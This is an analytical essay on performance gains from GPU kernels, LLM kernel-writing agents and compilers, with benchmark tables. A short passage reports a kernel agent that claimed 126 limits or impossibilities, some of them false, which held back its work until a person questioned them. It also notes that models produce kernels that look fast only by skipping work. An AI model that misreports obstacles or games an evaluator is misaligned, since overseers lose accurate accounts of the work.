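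Once experts had repaired attention for the B200, the next improvement was much smaller. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, beat version 4 by 7.3% on average over 24 test cases. Within that set the largest gain, 13%, came in the forward pass without masking, where they had replaced the running maximum with a fixed value, along with other changes. With masking, which stops a position from using later text, the forward pass became 1.5% slower. A separate comparison on the benchmark suite TritonBench showed larger average gains, 13.4% in the forward pass and 24.4% in the backward pass. (AI agents have also worked on this kernel, in a system described in *AVO* (2026).)

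New hardware has moved the bottleneck again. The B300, an updated Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that a kernel using 4-bit and 8-bit numbers ran up to 1.74 times as fast on the B300 as version 4 in BF16. On the B200, converting the softmax weights to 4 bits had lengthened the step that was already the bottleneck. The same paper predicts that Rubin will have faster matrix units than the B200 but will compute ordinary exponentials no faster than the B300. Chips within one generation can also need different code. *MpFA* (2026) notes that kernels for Blackwell's consumer GPUs can't fully exploit its data-center GPUs, which have a separate memory for matrix results.

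### Software gains on an unchanged chip

If a new chip starts with badly tuned software, its speed should rise for some time after launch without any change to the hardware. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, makes this visible because companies submit results for the same systems repeatedly. NVIDIA compared two rounds, six months apart, for the GB300, a system built around the B300 chip. The figures are tokens, or pieces of text, per second per GPU:

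| Model and test | First round | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

The server test delivers requests over time and limits how long each may take, while the offline test supplies all the work at once. DeepSeek-R1 was new to the benchmark in the first round, while Llama 3.1 had been out for more than a year. Llama 3.1's smaller gains suggest that some of DeepSeek-R1's improvement came from engineers learning to run a new model rather than a new chip.

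In an extreme example, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported a 100-fold improvement in 26 days for the newly released DeepSeek V4. A gain that large reflects the poor first implementation more than any rate of progress, but it extends the retuning argument, since a new model can create the same kind of backlog as a new machine.

These are also gains for whole systems. For DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA credits faster kernels, the merging of several kernels into one, and a better division of requests among GPUs, which no kernel autotuner would provide. NVIDIA doesn't say how much each contributed, and engineers at NVIDIA and its partners did most of the work. The table therefore shows how much the software could still improve after launch, and an automatic tool might have achieved only part of that improvement.

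By September 2026 the software had improved again, by up to 1.6 times according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. This maximum and the earlier 2.77 may come from different tests, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. The doubling-time formula would turn the 2.77-fold gain into a doubling every four months, but the smaller maximum in the next round is one sign that this pace didn't last.

The next machine, Vera Rubin, brought another jump. In inference, which means running a finished model, Vera Rubin systems debuted at up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput. In training, NVIDIA (2026) found them 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as a well-optimized GB300 across seven benchmarks. Reruns with newer software were already faster on three of the seven. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes this pattern, in which hardware brings a jump every year and software adds gains continuously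 in between.

### What a faster repair is worth

The main objection to the retuning argument is that regaining 70% of peak on each chip only lets software keep pace with hardware. The record for attention kernels supports this objection. Their best speed rose from about 228 trillion operations a second on the A100 to 1,613 trillion on the B200, a factor of 7.1, while the chips' peak speed rose by a factor of 7.2. After two major rewrites by leading GPU programmers, the kernel reached almost the same share of peak speed as before.

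A simple model shows what the repairs are worth all the same. Suppose a new chip with twice the peak speed comes out every two years. Old code reaches 35% of peak on it, and repaired code reaches 70%. If the repair takes D months, the average over the chip's 24 months is:

average percent of peak = 35 × D/24 + 70 × (1 − D/24)

With D = 18 the average is 43.75%, and with D = 1 it is 68.5%. A company that waited 18 months for the repair would therefore need 57% more chips to do as much work over the two years as one that waited one month.

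During the wait, the new chip is no improvement at all for this kernel. Old code at 35% of a doubled peak runs exactly as fast as repaired code did at 70% of the old one. Taking that speed as 1, the averages for three successive chips are:

| Chip | Repair after 18 months | Repair after 1 month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.25 | 1.96 | 1.57 |
| Second | 2.50 | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| Third | 5.00 | 7.83 | 1.57 |

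Both columns double with each chip, so their ratio stays the same. The objection is therefore right that faster repair doesn't raise the long-run growth rate. Faster repair puts the user ahead by a fixed amount, about 15.5 months of hardware progress at this pace, and the user keeps that lead only if repair is just as fast for every later chip.

The size of the lead depends on what people would run in the meantime. If a vendor library already reaches 60% of peak at launch, the one-month repair yields only 11% more work over the two years. Attention on NVIDIA's chips is probably closer to this case, since cuDNN was not far behind.

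Without an automated tool, a kernel that no vendor maintains may never be repaired. If its percent of peak halved with every chip, its speed would never rise. A tool that kept it at 70% would then have a compounding lead over the neglected code, by a factor of 2 on the first new chip, 4 on the second and 8 on the third. The FlashAttention figures include only one fall of roughly this size, from 50–73% on the A100 to 35% on the H100, and the code that replaced it would not run at all on the next chip.

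## The case that language models differ in kind from earlier tools

Experts came up with the ideas behind each rewrite of attention. On the third view, a language model can also come up with such ideas, so it could add new programs to the set that an autotuner can only search.

### The argument in four steps

1. An earlier tool chooses among versions that a person has made expressible, through a template, a schedule or a list of compiler passes.
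2. Its gains end when it has found the best version in that set.
3. A language model can write any program, read documentation and profiles, and change the algorithm.
4. Its gains therefore need not end where an earlier tool's do.

The first step describes most tools so far quite well. The Orio template with 165 valid versions can never produce a 166th. The second step follows from the first. An expert can add a new trick to the template, but then the expert, not the tool, has found it.

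Most of the disagreement is about the third step. The programs a model writes in a few hundred attempts matter more than its ability to write any program. Because programs are text, a machine that types random characters can also write any program.

An experiment at NVIDIA suggests that the freedom to write any code can, on its own, even make a model's results worse. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had the small model GPT-5-mini write kernels for 59 problems on an H100. When it wrote low-level GPU code, its kernels averaged 0.40 times the speed of PyTorch, the standard neural-network library. With the same number of attempts in a restricted language with a grammar of about 170 lines, it reached 1.27 times PyTorch's speed. The restricted language exposes tile shapes, number formats and a few other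 choices experts consider important, so it is close to a template. It helped the weakest of three models most, and stronger models may need it less.

The fourth step is modest because it doesn't specify a gain and the roofline still limits performance. FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 71% of the B200's peak. Where it reaches 71%, a kernel that performs the same arithmetic can be at most 1.41 times as fast. Going further would require fewer operations or less precise numbers.

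### How a kernel-writing agent works

A person gives the agent a starting program, an evaluator that scores candidates, and instructions. The agent then repeats a loop:

```
archive = [starting kernel]
until the budget runs out:
  propose:  pick earlier versions, write a changed one
  compile:  on an error, give the message to the model and retry
  test:     compare outputs with a trusted slow version
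  profile:  time it, and find where the chip was waiting
  revise:   use the measurements to plan the next change
  keep:     add the version to the archive if it is good enough
```

A candidate with wrong outputs scores zero, however fast it is. This rule matters because models sometimes produce kernels that are fast only because they skip part of the work. Hari and colleagues timed one run of 40 attempts. The model accounted for 21% of the time, and compiling, running and profiling took the other 79%, so even an infinitely fast model would have shortened the run by only about a fifth.

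Many systems keep a population of candidates because the fastest version so far may not lead to faster ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two methods. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately. The other, MAP-Elites, groups programs by properties such as length and complexity and keeps good ones from each group, so near-copies of a single design don't fill the population.

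Systems also differ in what controls the search. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent, a fixed procedure picks earlier versions of the code and prompts a model to change them. In NVIDIA's *AVO*, the model decides which versions to read, what to try and when to run a test, and a supervisor steps in when progress stalls. In 24-hour runs, the best attention kernel for text generation on an H100 took 18.4 microseconds with the supervisor on and 34.6 with it off. This suggests that a long search can get stuck even when the model is free to write anything.

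An agent's instructions can also limit its search. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes eight agents that worked on FlashAttention-4. Some received a ranked list of techniques, which is a kind of search space written in English, and others could make any change to the code.

### AlphaEvolve's two kernels

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23%. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which by Amdahl's law implies that the kernel had taken about 5% of that time. The agent took days to do work that would have taken experts weeks.

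The kernel runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The baseline was a rule that experts had written for choosing tile sizes, and AlphaEvolve wrote a better one. It searched using half of the matrix shapes that the kernel's users had supplied, and the developers tested the new rule on the other half. The kernel's arithmetic stayed the same. An autotuner that timed every tile size for every shape could have found equally good tiles, but it would have had to search again for each new shape. The new rule is valuable, but it is a better way of choosing from options that experts had already defined.

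AlphaEvolve's attention result fits the argument better. The agent edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention on a GPU, which engineers rarely modify, and made the kernel up to 32.5% faster. No template covered those edits. But the baseline was the compiler's output for one model configuration, so the figure isn't a comparison with cuDNN.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further uses. The agent had found better cache policies in two days, a task that had previously taken people months, and had contributed a circuit to the next generation of TPUs. The payment company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's kernels and doesn't say how well optimized Klarna's training code was beforehand.

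### Attention kernels past the experts' versions

AVO's baselines were much stronger. Over seven days on B200 GPUs, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions of an attention kernel. The best ran at up to 1,668 trillion operations a second. With masking, it was 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Without masking, it beat cuDNN by about 2% on long sequences and roughly tied with both baselines on shorter ones.

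The agent had optimized for exactly those tests, so its developers also tried 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking, most of them new to the agent. Across these, the kernel was on average 10% faster than cuDNN and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4. It beat FlashAttention-4 in 74 of the 80 cases, so the advantage is real, but 3% is a better estimate of its size than 10.5%.

The developers measured three of the agent's changes separately, each against the version just before it:

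| Change | Gain without masking | Gain with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a branch from the rescaling step | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Overlap the correction of one tile with the multiplication of another | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Redistribute registers among groups of threads | 2.1% | about 0 |

The first change is to how the code rescales the running output O when a larger score appears. The agent's earlier version checked whether any thread needed the correction and skipped it if none did, but the check forced threads to wait for one another. The new version always computes a rescaling factor and substitutes 1 when no correction is needed, which takes less time than the waiting. The change also let the agent use a faster way of ordering memory operations.

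The agent's first two changes rearranged the program, so an autotuner would have needed a new template to make them. The third changed three register counts from 192, 80 and 48 to 184, 88 and 56, which an autotuner could have done if someone had made those counts tunable. All these gains are measured against the agent's own previous versions, so the 8.1% gain may come partly from fixing a weakness the agent had introduced.

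On other kernels, the gain depended heavily on the baseline. After seven days on the B300, the agent had produced code about 5% faster than NVIDIA's library for triangle attention, an operation used in predicting protein structures. For a newer attention variant, its code was up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source library. In shorter runs on the H100, its code was faster than the expert reference on 60% of the test cases for one kernel and 10.5% for another.

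#### Kernels that needed a person's questions

A later project covered many more uses of attention, with more mixed results. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes KernelSeek, an agent that wrote forward-pass attention kernels without NVIDIA's kernel libraries. On average, its kernels were 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on the H200, a GPU closely related to the H100, and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on the B200.

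Those figures fall to 1.10 and 1.07 when the baseline in each case is the fastest kernel available, often cuDNN's. On the dense workloads typical of the FlashAttention papers, KernelSeek's kernels ran at 0.99 times the speed of the best alternative on the H200 and 0.92 times on the B200. They did best on a set of short jobs, where part of the gain came from lower kernel-launch overhead.

KernelSeek also depended on a person. Over 16 sessions, the person sent 162 messages, many of them questions, while the agent used its tools about 11,500 times. The person wrote no kernel code, but the large gains followed questions that made the agent look elsewhere or recheck a limit it had claimed. In one case, the agent concluded that a shortage of registers capped the kernel's speed at 0.84 times the baseline. The person asked whether the limit was real, and the agent then reached about 0.95 times the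 baseline.

The agent claimed a limit or an impossibility 126 times in its messages. At least some of those limits came from its own design, not the hardware. In another case, an evolutionary search on the B200 had stalled at 0.78 times the speed of FlashAttention-4, although its kernel already used fewer clock cycles. When the person asked where the time was going, the agent profiled the whole call and found slow copying on the host computer, outside the kernel. Fixing that closed the gap.

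Oliaro and colleagues had earlier built an agent that worked without human involvement. Its controller chose from 16 hand-written techniques and passed documentation and profiles to the model. After 62 hours and $660 of model use, its best kernel ran at about half the speed of FlashAttention-3, with no improvement after step 35 of 133. KernelSeek reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same 26 tests. Each agent had only one run, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related kernel.

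The failed agent partly supports the argument, because its menu of 16 techniques limited what it tried. But the better agent had no such menu, and a person's questions still determined where it searched. AVO worked without a person, so not every agent needs this guidance, though AVO could consult the source code of FlashAttention-4.

These are the main results together:

| System and kernel | Chip | Search | Baseline | Gain |
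|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, matrix multiplication | TPU | Days | Experts' tile-size rule | 23% on average |
| AlphaEvolve, attention | GPU | Not given | Compiler output | Up to 32.5% |
| AVO, attention | B200 | 7 days | cuDNN | Up to 3.5% in the main tests |
| AVO, attention | B200 | 7 days | FlashAttention-4 | Up to 10.5% in the main tests |
| KernelSeek, attention | H200 | 12 sessions with a person | Fastest available kernel | 10% on average |
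| KernelSeek, attention | B200 | 4 sessions with a person | Fastest available kernel | 7% on average |

### New algorithms and running code

Proponents also argue that a model can change the algorithm, and the best evidence for this comes from mathematics. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

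When a 4 × 4 method with m multiplications is applied recursively to large N × N matrices, the total number of multiplications grows as N to the power log₄ m. Reducing m from 49 to 48 lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. For N = 4096, which takes six levels of recursion, this saves 1 − (48/49)⁶, or about 12%, of the multiplications, before counting any extra additions. Gemini's 23% speedup came from the choice of tiles, not from this discovery.

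Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, show the same difference between finding a new algorithm and speeding up a program. FFTW, a widely used autotuning library from the late 1990s, computes these transforms. A transform of length a × b can be split into shorter transforms of lengths a and b, which can often be split again. FFTW times different combinations on the user's machine and keeps a fast one. A length of 1,024 has 512 ordered factorizations, counting 1,024 itself. But FFTW selects among known methods, and the best of those need a number of operations proportional to n log n for a transform of length n.

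In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that go very slightly below that count of n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). According to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), the company proved in November that the minimum in the standard linear-circuit model is about n√(log n). For a million numbers, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the two formulas differ by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constant factors.

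FFTW could not have produced this result by choosing among its known splits, so the result is better evidence of a difference in kind than any kernel in the table. But it is a result about operation counts, not a measured speedup. The constants that the formulas omit could cancel the saving at practical sizes, and large transforms on GPUs are often memory-bound, so less arithmetic alone may not make them faster.

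Some algorithm changes do speed up running code. *Xe-Forge* (2026) reports a 23-fold speedup over the faster of PyTorch and its compiler, on an Intel GPU kernel that combines batched matrix multiplication with later steps. The system merged a summation and a normalization into a single pass, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Programmers have merged steps like this for years, though.

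### Superoptimizers already searched without templates

Superoptimizers are an old exception to the first step of the argument. They discover optimizations without templates, through a search that takes a lot of computation. Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer tried every possible sequence of machine instructions, starting with the shortest. Lopes and Regehr compare it with later tools, including STOKE, which makes random changes to code for x86 processors, and Souper, which uses a logic solver on a compiler's intermediate code.

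One of their examples is a three-instruction idiom that isolates the lowest bit of a number and flips it:

```
((x << 31) >> 31) + 1    becomes    ~x & 1
```

The first version shifts the number left, shifts it back and adds 1. The second inverts the bits and keeps only the lowest bit, which takes two instructions. A tool can find the second version by trying combinations of instructions, so nobody has to list it in advance.

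Superoptimizers are limited by the length of the code they search for. Suppose there are 50 choices for each instruction and a tool checks a billion sequences a second. It can check all sequences of six instructions in 16 seconds, but all sequences of twelve would take about 7,700 years. Random search and solvers can handle longer sequences, but the basic difficulty remains. By comparison, KernelSeek's attention kernel for the H200 has about 3,600 lines.

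So tools could depart from the template long before language models existed. Language models are much better at predicting which long programs are worth trying, which lets them find programs that no superoptimizer would find in practice. One could still call this a difference in degree, since both kinds of tool search the space of all programs.

Superoptimizers still have two advantages over kernel-writing agents. Many superoptimizers prove that the new code is equivalent to the old, whereas agents usually only test it on sample inputs. Developers can also add the general rewrites a superoptimizer finds to a compiler, which then applies them to every program it translates, while an agent's attention kernel speeds up only attention.

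### Are the models recombining published tricks?

A sceptic could accept all these speedups and still deny that the models invent anything. Many expert kernels, papers and tutorials are online, and a model may have learned its optimizations from them. It would then work like an autotuner whose search space is everything that programmers have published.

An AVO experiment tested part of this by removing the agent's knowledge base, which held GPU documentation and existing kernels. In 24-hour runs, the best time for one attention task rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 microseconds. The best time for a kernel used in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text, rose from 327 to 374 microseconds. The agent therefore didn't depend heavily on those files. But the experiment didn't include the seven-day attention run, and the model still had what it learned in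 training.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) classified every edit in 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on mathematical and programming-contest problems. The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings, as an autotuner does. Changes to the program's structure were more likely to improve the score but much rarer. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

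They then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used an ordinary optimizer to tune only the numbers, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final result. In the most extreme case, a tuned intermediate program scored 0.886, while the language models had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations. The late part of these runs was mostly an inefficient form of autotuning. The structure that made such scores possible came from earlier edits or from the starting program. None of these tasks involved GPU kernels.

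The objection that language models only recombine published ideas is also weaker than it first appears. FlashAttention itself combined tiling with a running calculation of softmax, and both are simple on their own. If a model combines two published ideas that no expert has combined, it has written a program that no existing template contains. The objection holds only if an expert had already published the combination or existing tools could have found it.

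### An observation that would separate kind from degree

A speedup over an expert's kernel isn't enough to settle the question, because an autotuner can beat an expert too. A better test would use a new chip for which nobody has published a good version of some kernel. It would compare the best existing templates, exhaustively tuned, with what an agent writes from the chip's documentation and the old code. The agent would get no human hints and no expert solution for the new chip.

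If the tuned templates matched the agent's kernel, the agent would differ from earlier autotuners only in degree, perhaps in the cost or speed of its search. If the agent's kernel still clearly outperformed them, the testers could add its new structure to the templates and tune again. If that closed the gap, it would show that the agent had extended the search space, something earlier autotuners left to people. Repeating the test on later chips would show whether the agent could do so reliably.

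AVO's attention result nearly meets these conditions, but the agent had the source of FlashAttention-4, which experts had already redesigned for the B200. KernelSeek also falls short, because a person's questions guided it. The most informative attempt would have been on the B200 before FlashAttention-4 existed.

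## How much newer compilers have sped up the same programs

Proebsting assumed that optimization makes a typical program four times as fast. Kevin Scott tested that assumption in *On Proebsting's Law*. He used a Digital workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor and SPEC95, a set of real programs that the industry consortium SPEC publishes for comparing computers. Eight of the programs, including a compiler and a program that plays Go, work mainly with integers. The other nine are scientific programs that work with floating-point numbers.

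Scott compiled the programs at -O0 and averaged three runs of each. The optimized speeds were the manufacturer's published results for a nearly identical machine, and the manufacturer could choose different compiler flags for each program. Optimization made the integer programs 2.4 to 5.0 times as fast, with a mean of 3.3. For the floating-point programs the range was 3.5 to 17.3 and the mean 8.1. Spread over Scott's 45 years of compiler research, these means give:

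integer: 45 / log₂ 3.3 = 26 years per doubling, or 2.7% a year

floating point: 45 / log₂ 8.1 = 15 years per doubling, or 4.8% a year

For floating point, Scott reported a doubling time of 16 years and a speedup of 4.9% a year. These figures don't match, since 4.9% a year doubles speed in 14.5 years. The 16 years may come from a geometric mean, the usual average for speedups. A few very large ratios distort it less than they distort an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the nine ratios is about 6.9, which gives a doubling time of 16 years.

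The floating-point result has a bigger problem. Scott's unoptimized Fortran code came from GNU's compiler, while the optimized results came from the manufacturer, so the ratio reflects any difference between the compilers as well as the effect of optimization. Two programs, mgrid and applu, ran about 17 times as fast in the manufacturer's version. Without them, the mean ratio falls to 5.6 and the doubling time rises to 18 years, which coincidentally matches Proebsting's own figure.

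### Why unoptimized code is a poor baseline

The programmer Arseny Kapoulkine's 2022 blog post, also called *On Proebsting's Law*, bears out Lopes and Regehr's objection that "unoptimized" has no fixed meaning. Kapoulkine compiled a graphics library with two versions of LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler, released in 2010 and 2020. These are the times for one routine, which decompresses data:

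| Setting | LLVM 2.7 (2010) | LLVM 11 (2020) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| -O0 | 21.3 ms | 18.9 ms | 1.13× |
| -O2 | 5.1 ms | 4.6 ms | 1.11× |
| Ratio of -O0 to -O2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | |

The optimized code became 11% faster, but the ratio that Proebsting proposed to measure fell slightly, because the unoptimized code had improved even more.

Higher optimization levels can change too. *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a study that academic researchers posted on the LLVM developers' forum, timed eight SPEC programs with seven versions of Clang. At -O1, two of the programs ran more than twice as fast with Clang 14 as with Clang 12. At -O2, one of the two sped up by 4% and the other slowed down by 1%. LLVM's developers had probably added an optimization to -O1 that -O2 already included.

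Several people have run the better test, which compares an old and a new compiler on the same machine at the same high optimization setting. In most of these tests, the compilers were one to ten years apart.

### GCC from 2003 to 2010

Vladimir Makarov, an engineer at Red Hat, timed nine GCC releases, from 3.2.3 to 4.5.0, on the SPEC2000 programs. Derek Jones fitted a trend to the results in Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time*. His model allowed for differences between programs, so that an unusual result on one program would not be mistaken for a general improvement.

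On the 12 integer programs, performance rose 0.6% per release for 32-bit code and 1.4% for 64-bit code. The releases came roughly a year apart, so at these rates performance would take about 116 and 50 years to double. The yearly rate for 64-bit code is probably a little higher than 1.4%, because two of its six releases appeared only a month apart. The benchmark derived from GCC itself improved more than average, gaining 11% between the first release and the last, while the compression program gzip gained 2%.

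Floating-point programs written in C gained 1.4% per release in 64-bit code but 12% in 32-bit code. A gain of 12% a year would double speed in six years, far faster than Proebsting's Law. But the suite has only four such programs, and the standard error was 5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence of a general trend.

Jones thought the integer gains were hardly worth bothering about and offered two opposing explanations. GCC might already have had every worthwhile optimization, or its developers might have tuned it to these programs years before, so that the newer optimizations helped other kinds of code. SPEC2000 was ten years old by the last release. In a 2010 message announcing the results to the GCC mailing list, Makarov wrote that even this suite took a long time to run on the fastest machine available to him, and he ruled out switching to SPEC2006 in the near future.

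Another difficulty is that the 32-bit and 64-bit tests may have run on different processors. In an earlier round of the same tests, Makarov (2009), in *New GCC releases comparison and comparison of GCC4.4 and LLVM2.5 on SPEC2000*, used a Pentium 4 for 32-bit code and a Core i7 for 64-bit code. LLVM's founder, Chris Lattner (2009), objected in the same discussion that this changed both the processor and the type of code. If the later round used the same two machines, the difference between 0.6% and 1.4% may reflect the processors as much as the code.

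### LLVM from 2010 to 2025

LLVM 11 produced faster code than LLVM 2.7 for ten of the twelve routines that Kapoulkine timed at -O2. The largest cut in running time was 26%, and two routines became 4–5% slower. Kapoulkine summed this up as code that ran 10–20% faster after about 10.5 years. The middle of that range gives:

10.5 / log₂ 1.15 = 52 years per doubling

The geometric mean of the twelve speedups is 1.13, which implies a doubling time of 60 years. A gain of 10% would imply a doubling time of 76 years, and a gain of 20% would imply 40 years. Compiling the library at -O2 took 1.35 seconds instead of 0.62, and the compiled code was 24% larger.

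Kapoulkine suggested rewriting the law as a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing. Two compiler versions can support the 50 years but can't show that progress is slowing. *Performance Regression in LLVM* covers more dates, with versions from 2019 to 2025 on one Intel Xeon server. At -O2, the geometric means of its eight speedups over Clang 8 are:

| Clang version | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
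|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over Clang 8 | 4.4% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 11.2% |

These gains are small and uneven across programs, but they don't shrink over time. Most of the last increase came from the video encoder x264. Compared with Clang 8, it ran 1.21 times as fast with Clang 18 and 1.47 times as fast with Clang 20. Without x264, the total gain over six years is about 7%. The Perl interpreter and a chess program were both slower with Clang 20 than with Clang 14.

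The researchers then used each version to build the same release of Clang and timed the resulting programs on a large compilation job. The one built with the newest version ran 1.8% faster than the one built with the oldest. At that rate, speed would double every 240 years. Clang is a large program whose developers know compilers well, so it may have had less to gain than most software.

### One program can carry the average

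Within days of SPEC replacing its 2017 suite in May 2026, Ryan Smith used the new suite to compare LLVM 20.1.8 with LLVM 22.1.4 in ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers*. He tested laptop and desktop systems with chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. With all cores busy, the integer score rose by 4.0% on the Intel system, 5.0% on the AMD and 6.5% on the NVIDIA. The two major versions are about a year apart, so compilers seemed to be keeping up with Proebsting's Law or beating it.

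Nearly all of the gain came from one of the 14 integer programs, sealcrypto, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. It became 63% faster on the Intel system, 90% on the AMD system and 129% on the NVIDIA system. SPEC's overall score is a geometric mean, so on the Intel system this one program raised it by

1.63^(1/14) − 1 = 3.6%

which is most of the 4.0%. The other 13 programs gained less than 0.5% on average on all three systems. The floating-point scores rose by 1.6%, 2.2% and 7.9%. On the NVIDIA system, a translation program called marian more than doubled in speed and supplied most of the 7.9%. ServeTheHome notes that marian still scored only slightly higher there than on the AMD system, so LLVM 22 may mainly have removed a bottleneck specific to the NVIDIA chip.

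*SPEC INT 2026 Intel i9 12900KS O3 LLVM 21*, a result file from the personal technical site jia.je, gives an overall integer score of 4.88 on one Intel desktop processor. The matching file for LLVM 22 gives 5.13. The entire difference comes from the Sealcrypto benchmark, whose score rose from 4.99 to 10.2.

ServeTheHome could not say which change to LLVM was responsible. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) describes one candidate in connection with the chess program Stockfish. LLVM 22 can recognize code that multiplies two 64-bit numbers piece by piece and replace it with the processor's own multiply instruction. Encryption software does a lot of this arithmetic, so the same change could explain sealcrypto's gain, but this is a guess.

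In *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled all 52 programs in the SPEC CPU2026 suite with GCC 13 and GCC 15 and ran them on an Intel Xeon. For 43 programs, the number of instructions executed and the number completed per clock cycle both changed by less than 10%. With GCC 15, the chess engine Stockfish ran in 42% of the time it took with GCC 13. A program that searches large graphs took 26% longer with GCC 15, although it executed as many instructions.

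Much of Stockfish's time goes into a small neural network that multiplies 8-bit numbers. GCC 14 converted these numbers to 16 bits by adding an offset to each input and subtracting a correction later, while GCC 15 converts them directly. In jia.je's timings at -O3, one neural-network test took 77 seconds with GCC 14 and 49 with GCC 15. GCC 14 was even faster, at 32 seconds, when a flag let it use every instruction the chip had, including one that multiplies and adds 8-bit numbers in a single step.

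### The rates side by side

The table converts each result to a yearly rate and a doubling time. Three of its comparisons need a word first.

SUSE, a Linux company, compared GCC 13 with GCC 15 on one recent AMD server chip that both compilers can target. Its *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15* reports a 5.9% gain in two years on the 2017 integer suite.

Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026*, compared GCC 13 with GCC 15 on the 2017 and 2026 suites. Integer programs compiled with GCC 15 ran 1.04 times as fast as with GCC 13 on the 2017 suite and 1.08 times as fast on the 2026 suite. For floating-point programs, the figures were 0.99 and 1.05.

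*Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) describes a tool that writes benchmark programs automatically. One generated program ran in about 27% less time when compiled at -O3 with GCC 14 than with GCC 5, a speedup of 1.37 over nine years. Compiling it took 42% longer with GCC 14.

| Test | Years | Total gain | Per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, integer, optimized against -O0 | 45 | 3.3× | 2.7% | 26 years |
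| Scott, floating point, arithmetic mean | 45 | 8.1× | 4.8% | 15 years |
| Scott, floating point, geometric mean | 45 | 6.9× | 4.4% | 16 years |
| Shape of Code, GCC 3.2–4.5, 32-bit integer | 7 | 0.6% per release | 0.6% | 116 years |
| Shape of Code, GCC 4.0–4.5, 64-bit integer | About 4 | 1.4% per release | 1.4% | 50 years |
| Shape of Code, 32-bit floating point in C | 7 | 12% per release | 12% | 6 years |
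| *L-Systems*, GCC 5–14, one generated program | 9 | 1.37× | 3.6% | 20 years |
| Kapoulkine, LLVM 2.7–11, graphics library | 10.5 | About 1.15× | 1.3% | 52 years |
| *Performance Regression in LLVM*, Clang 8–20, SPEC 2017 | 6 | 1.11× | 1.8% | 39 years |
| The same versions, building Clang | 6 | 1.02× | 0.3% | 240 years |
| SUSE, GCC 13–15, SPEC 2017 integer | 2 | 1.06× | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Li and colleagues, GCC 13–15, SPEC 2017 integer | 2 | 1.04× | 2.0% | 35 years |
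| Li and colleagues, GCC 13–15, SPEC 2026 integer | 2 | 1.08× | 3.9% | 18 years |
| ServeTheHome, LLVM 20–22, SPEC 2026 integer | About 1 | 1.04–1.07× | 4.0–6.5% | 11–18 years |
| The same test without sealcrypto | About 1 | Under 1.005× | Under 0.5% | Over a century |

Scott's rows show the whole contribution of optimization spread over 45 years, so they don't indicate how fast compilers were improving in 2001. The other rows measure recent progress. In the tests that covered at least six years and used human-written code, either integer programs or the graphics library, the rates range from 0.3% to 1.8% a year. This evidence fits well with Lopes and Regehr's opinion that 4% is too high.

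The recent rates are also lower than Scott's 45-year average for integer code, as one would expect if the largest gains from compilers came early. But the programs and baselines differ, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### Biases in both directions

The two results from Li and colleagues are the best evidence that benchmarks show less of a compiler's improvement as they age. The newer of the same two compilers, released two years apart, improved on the older by twice as much on the new suite's integer programs as on the old suite's. GCC's developers had been measuring their work on the 2017 programs for years and had probably already found the improvements that would speed them up. If so, tests on old suites understate how much a new compiler speeds up unfamiliar code.

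New benchmark suites can instead make compiler progress look too fast. SPEC forbids optimizations that help only its benchmarks, but compiler developers may study the programs and add any optimization that would also help similar software. ServeTheHome expects scores to rise fastest soon after a suite appears. If so, the first year's rate of improvement would be too high for later years and for programs that compiler developers never study.

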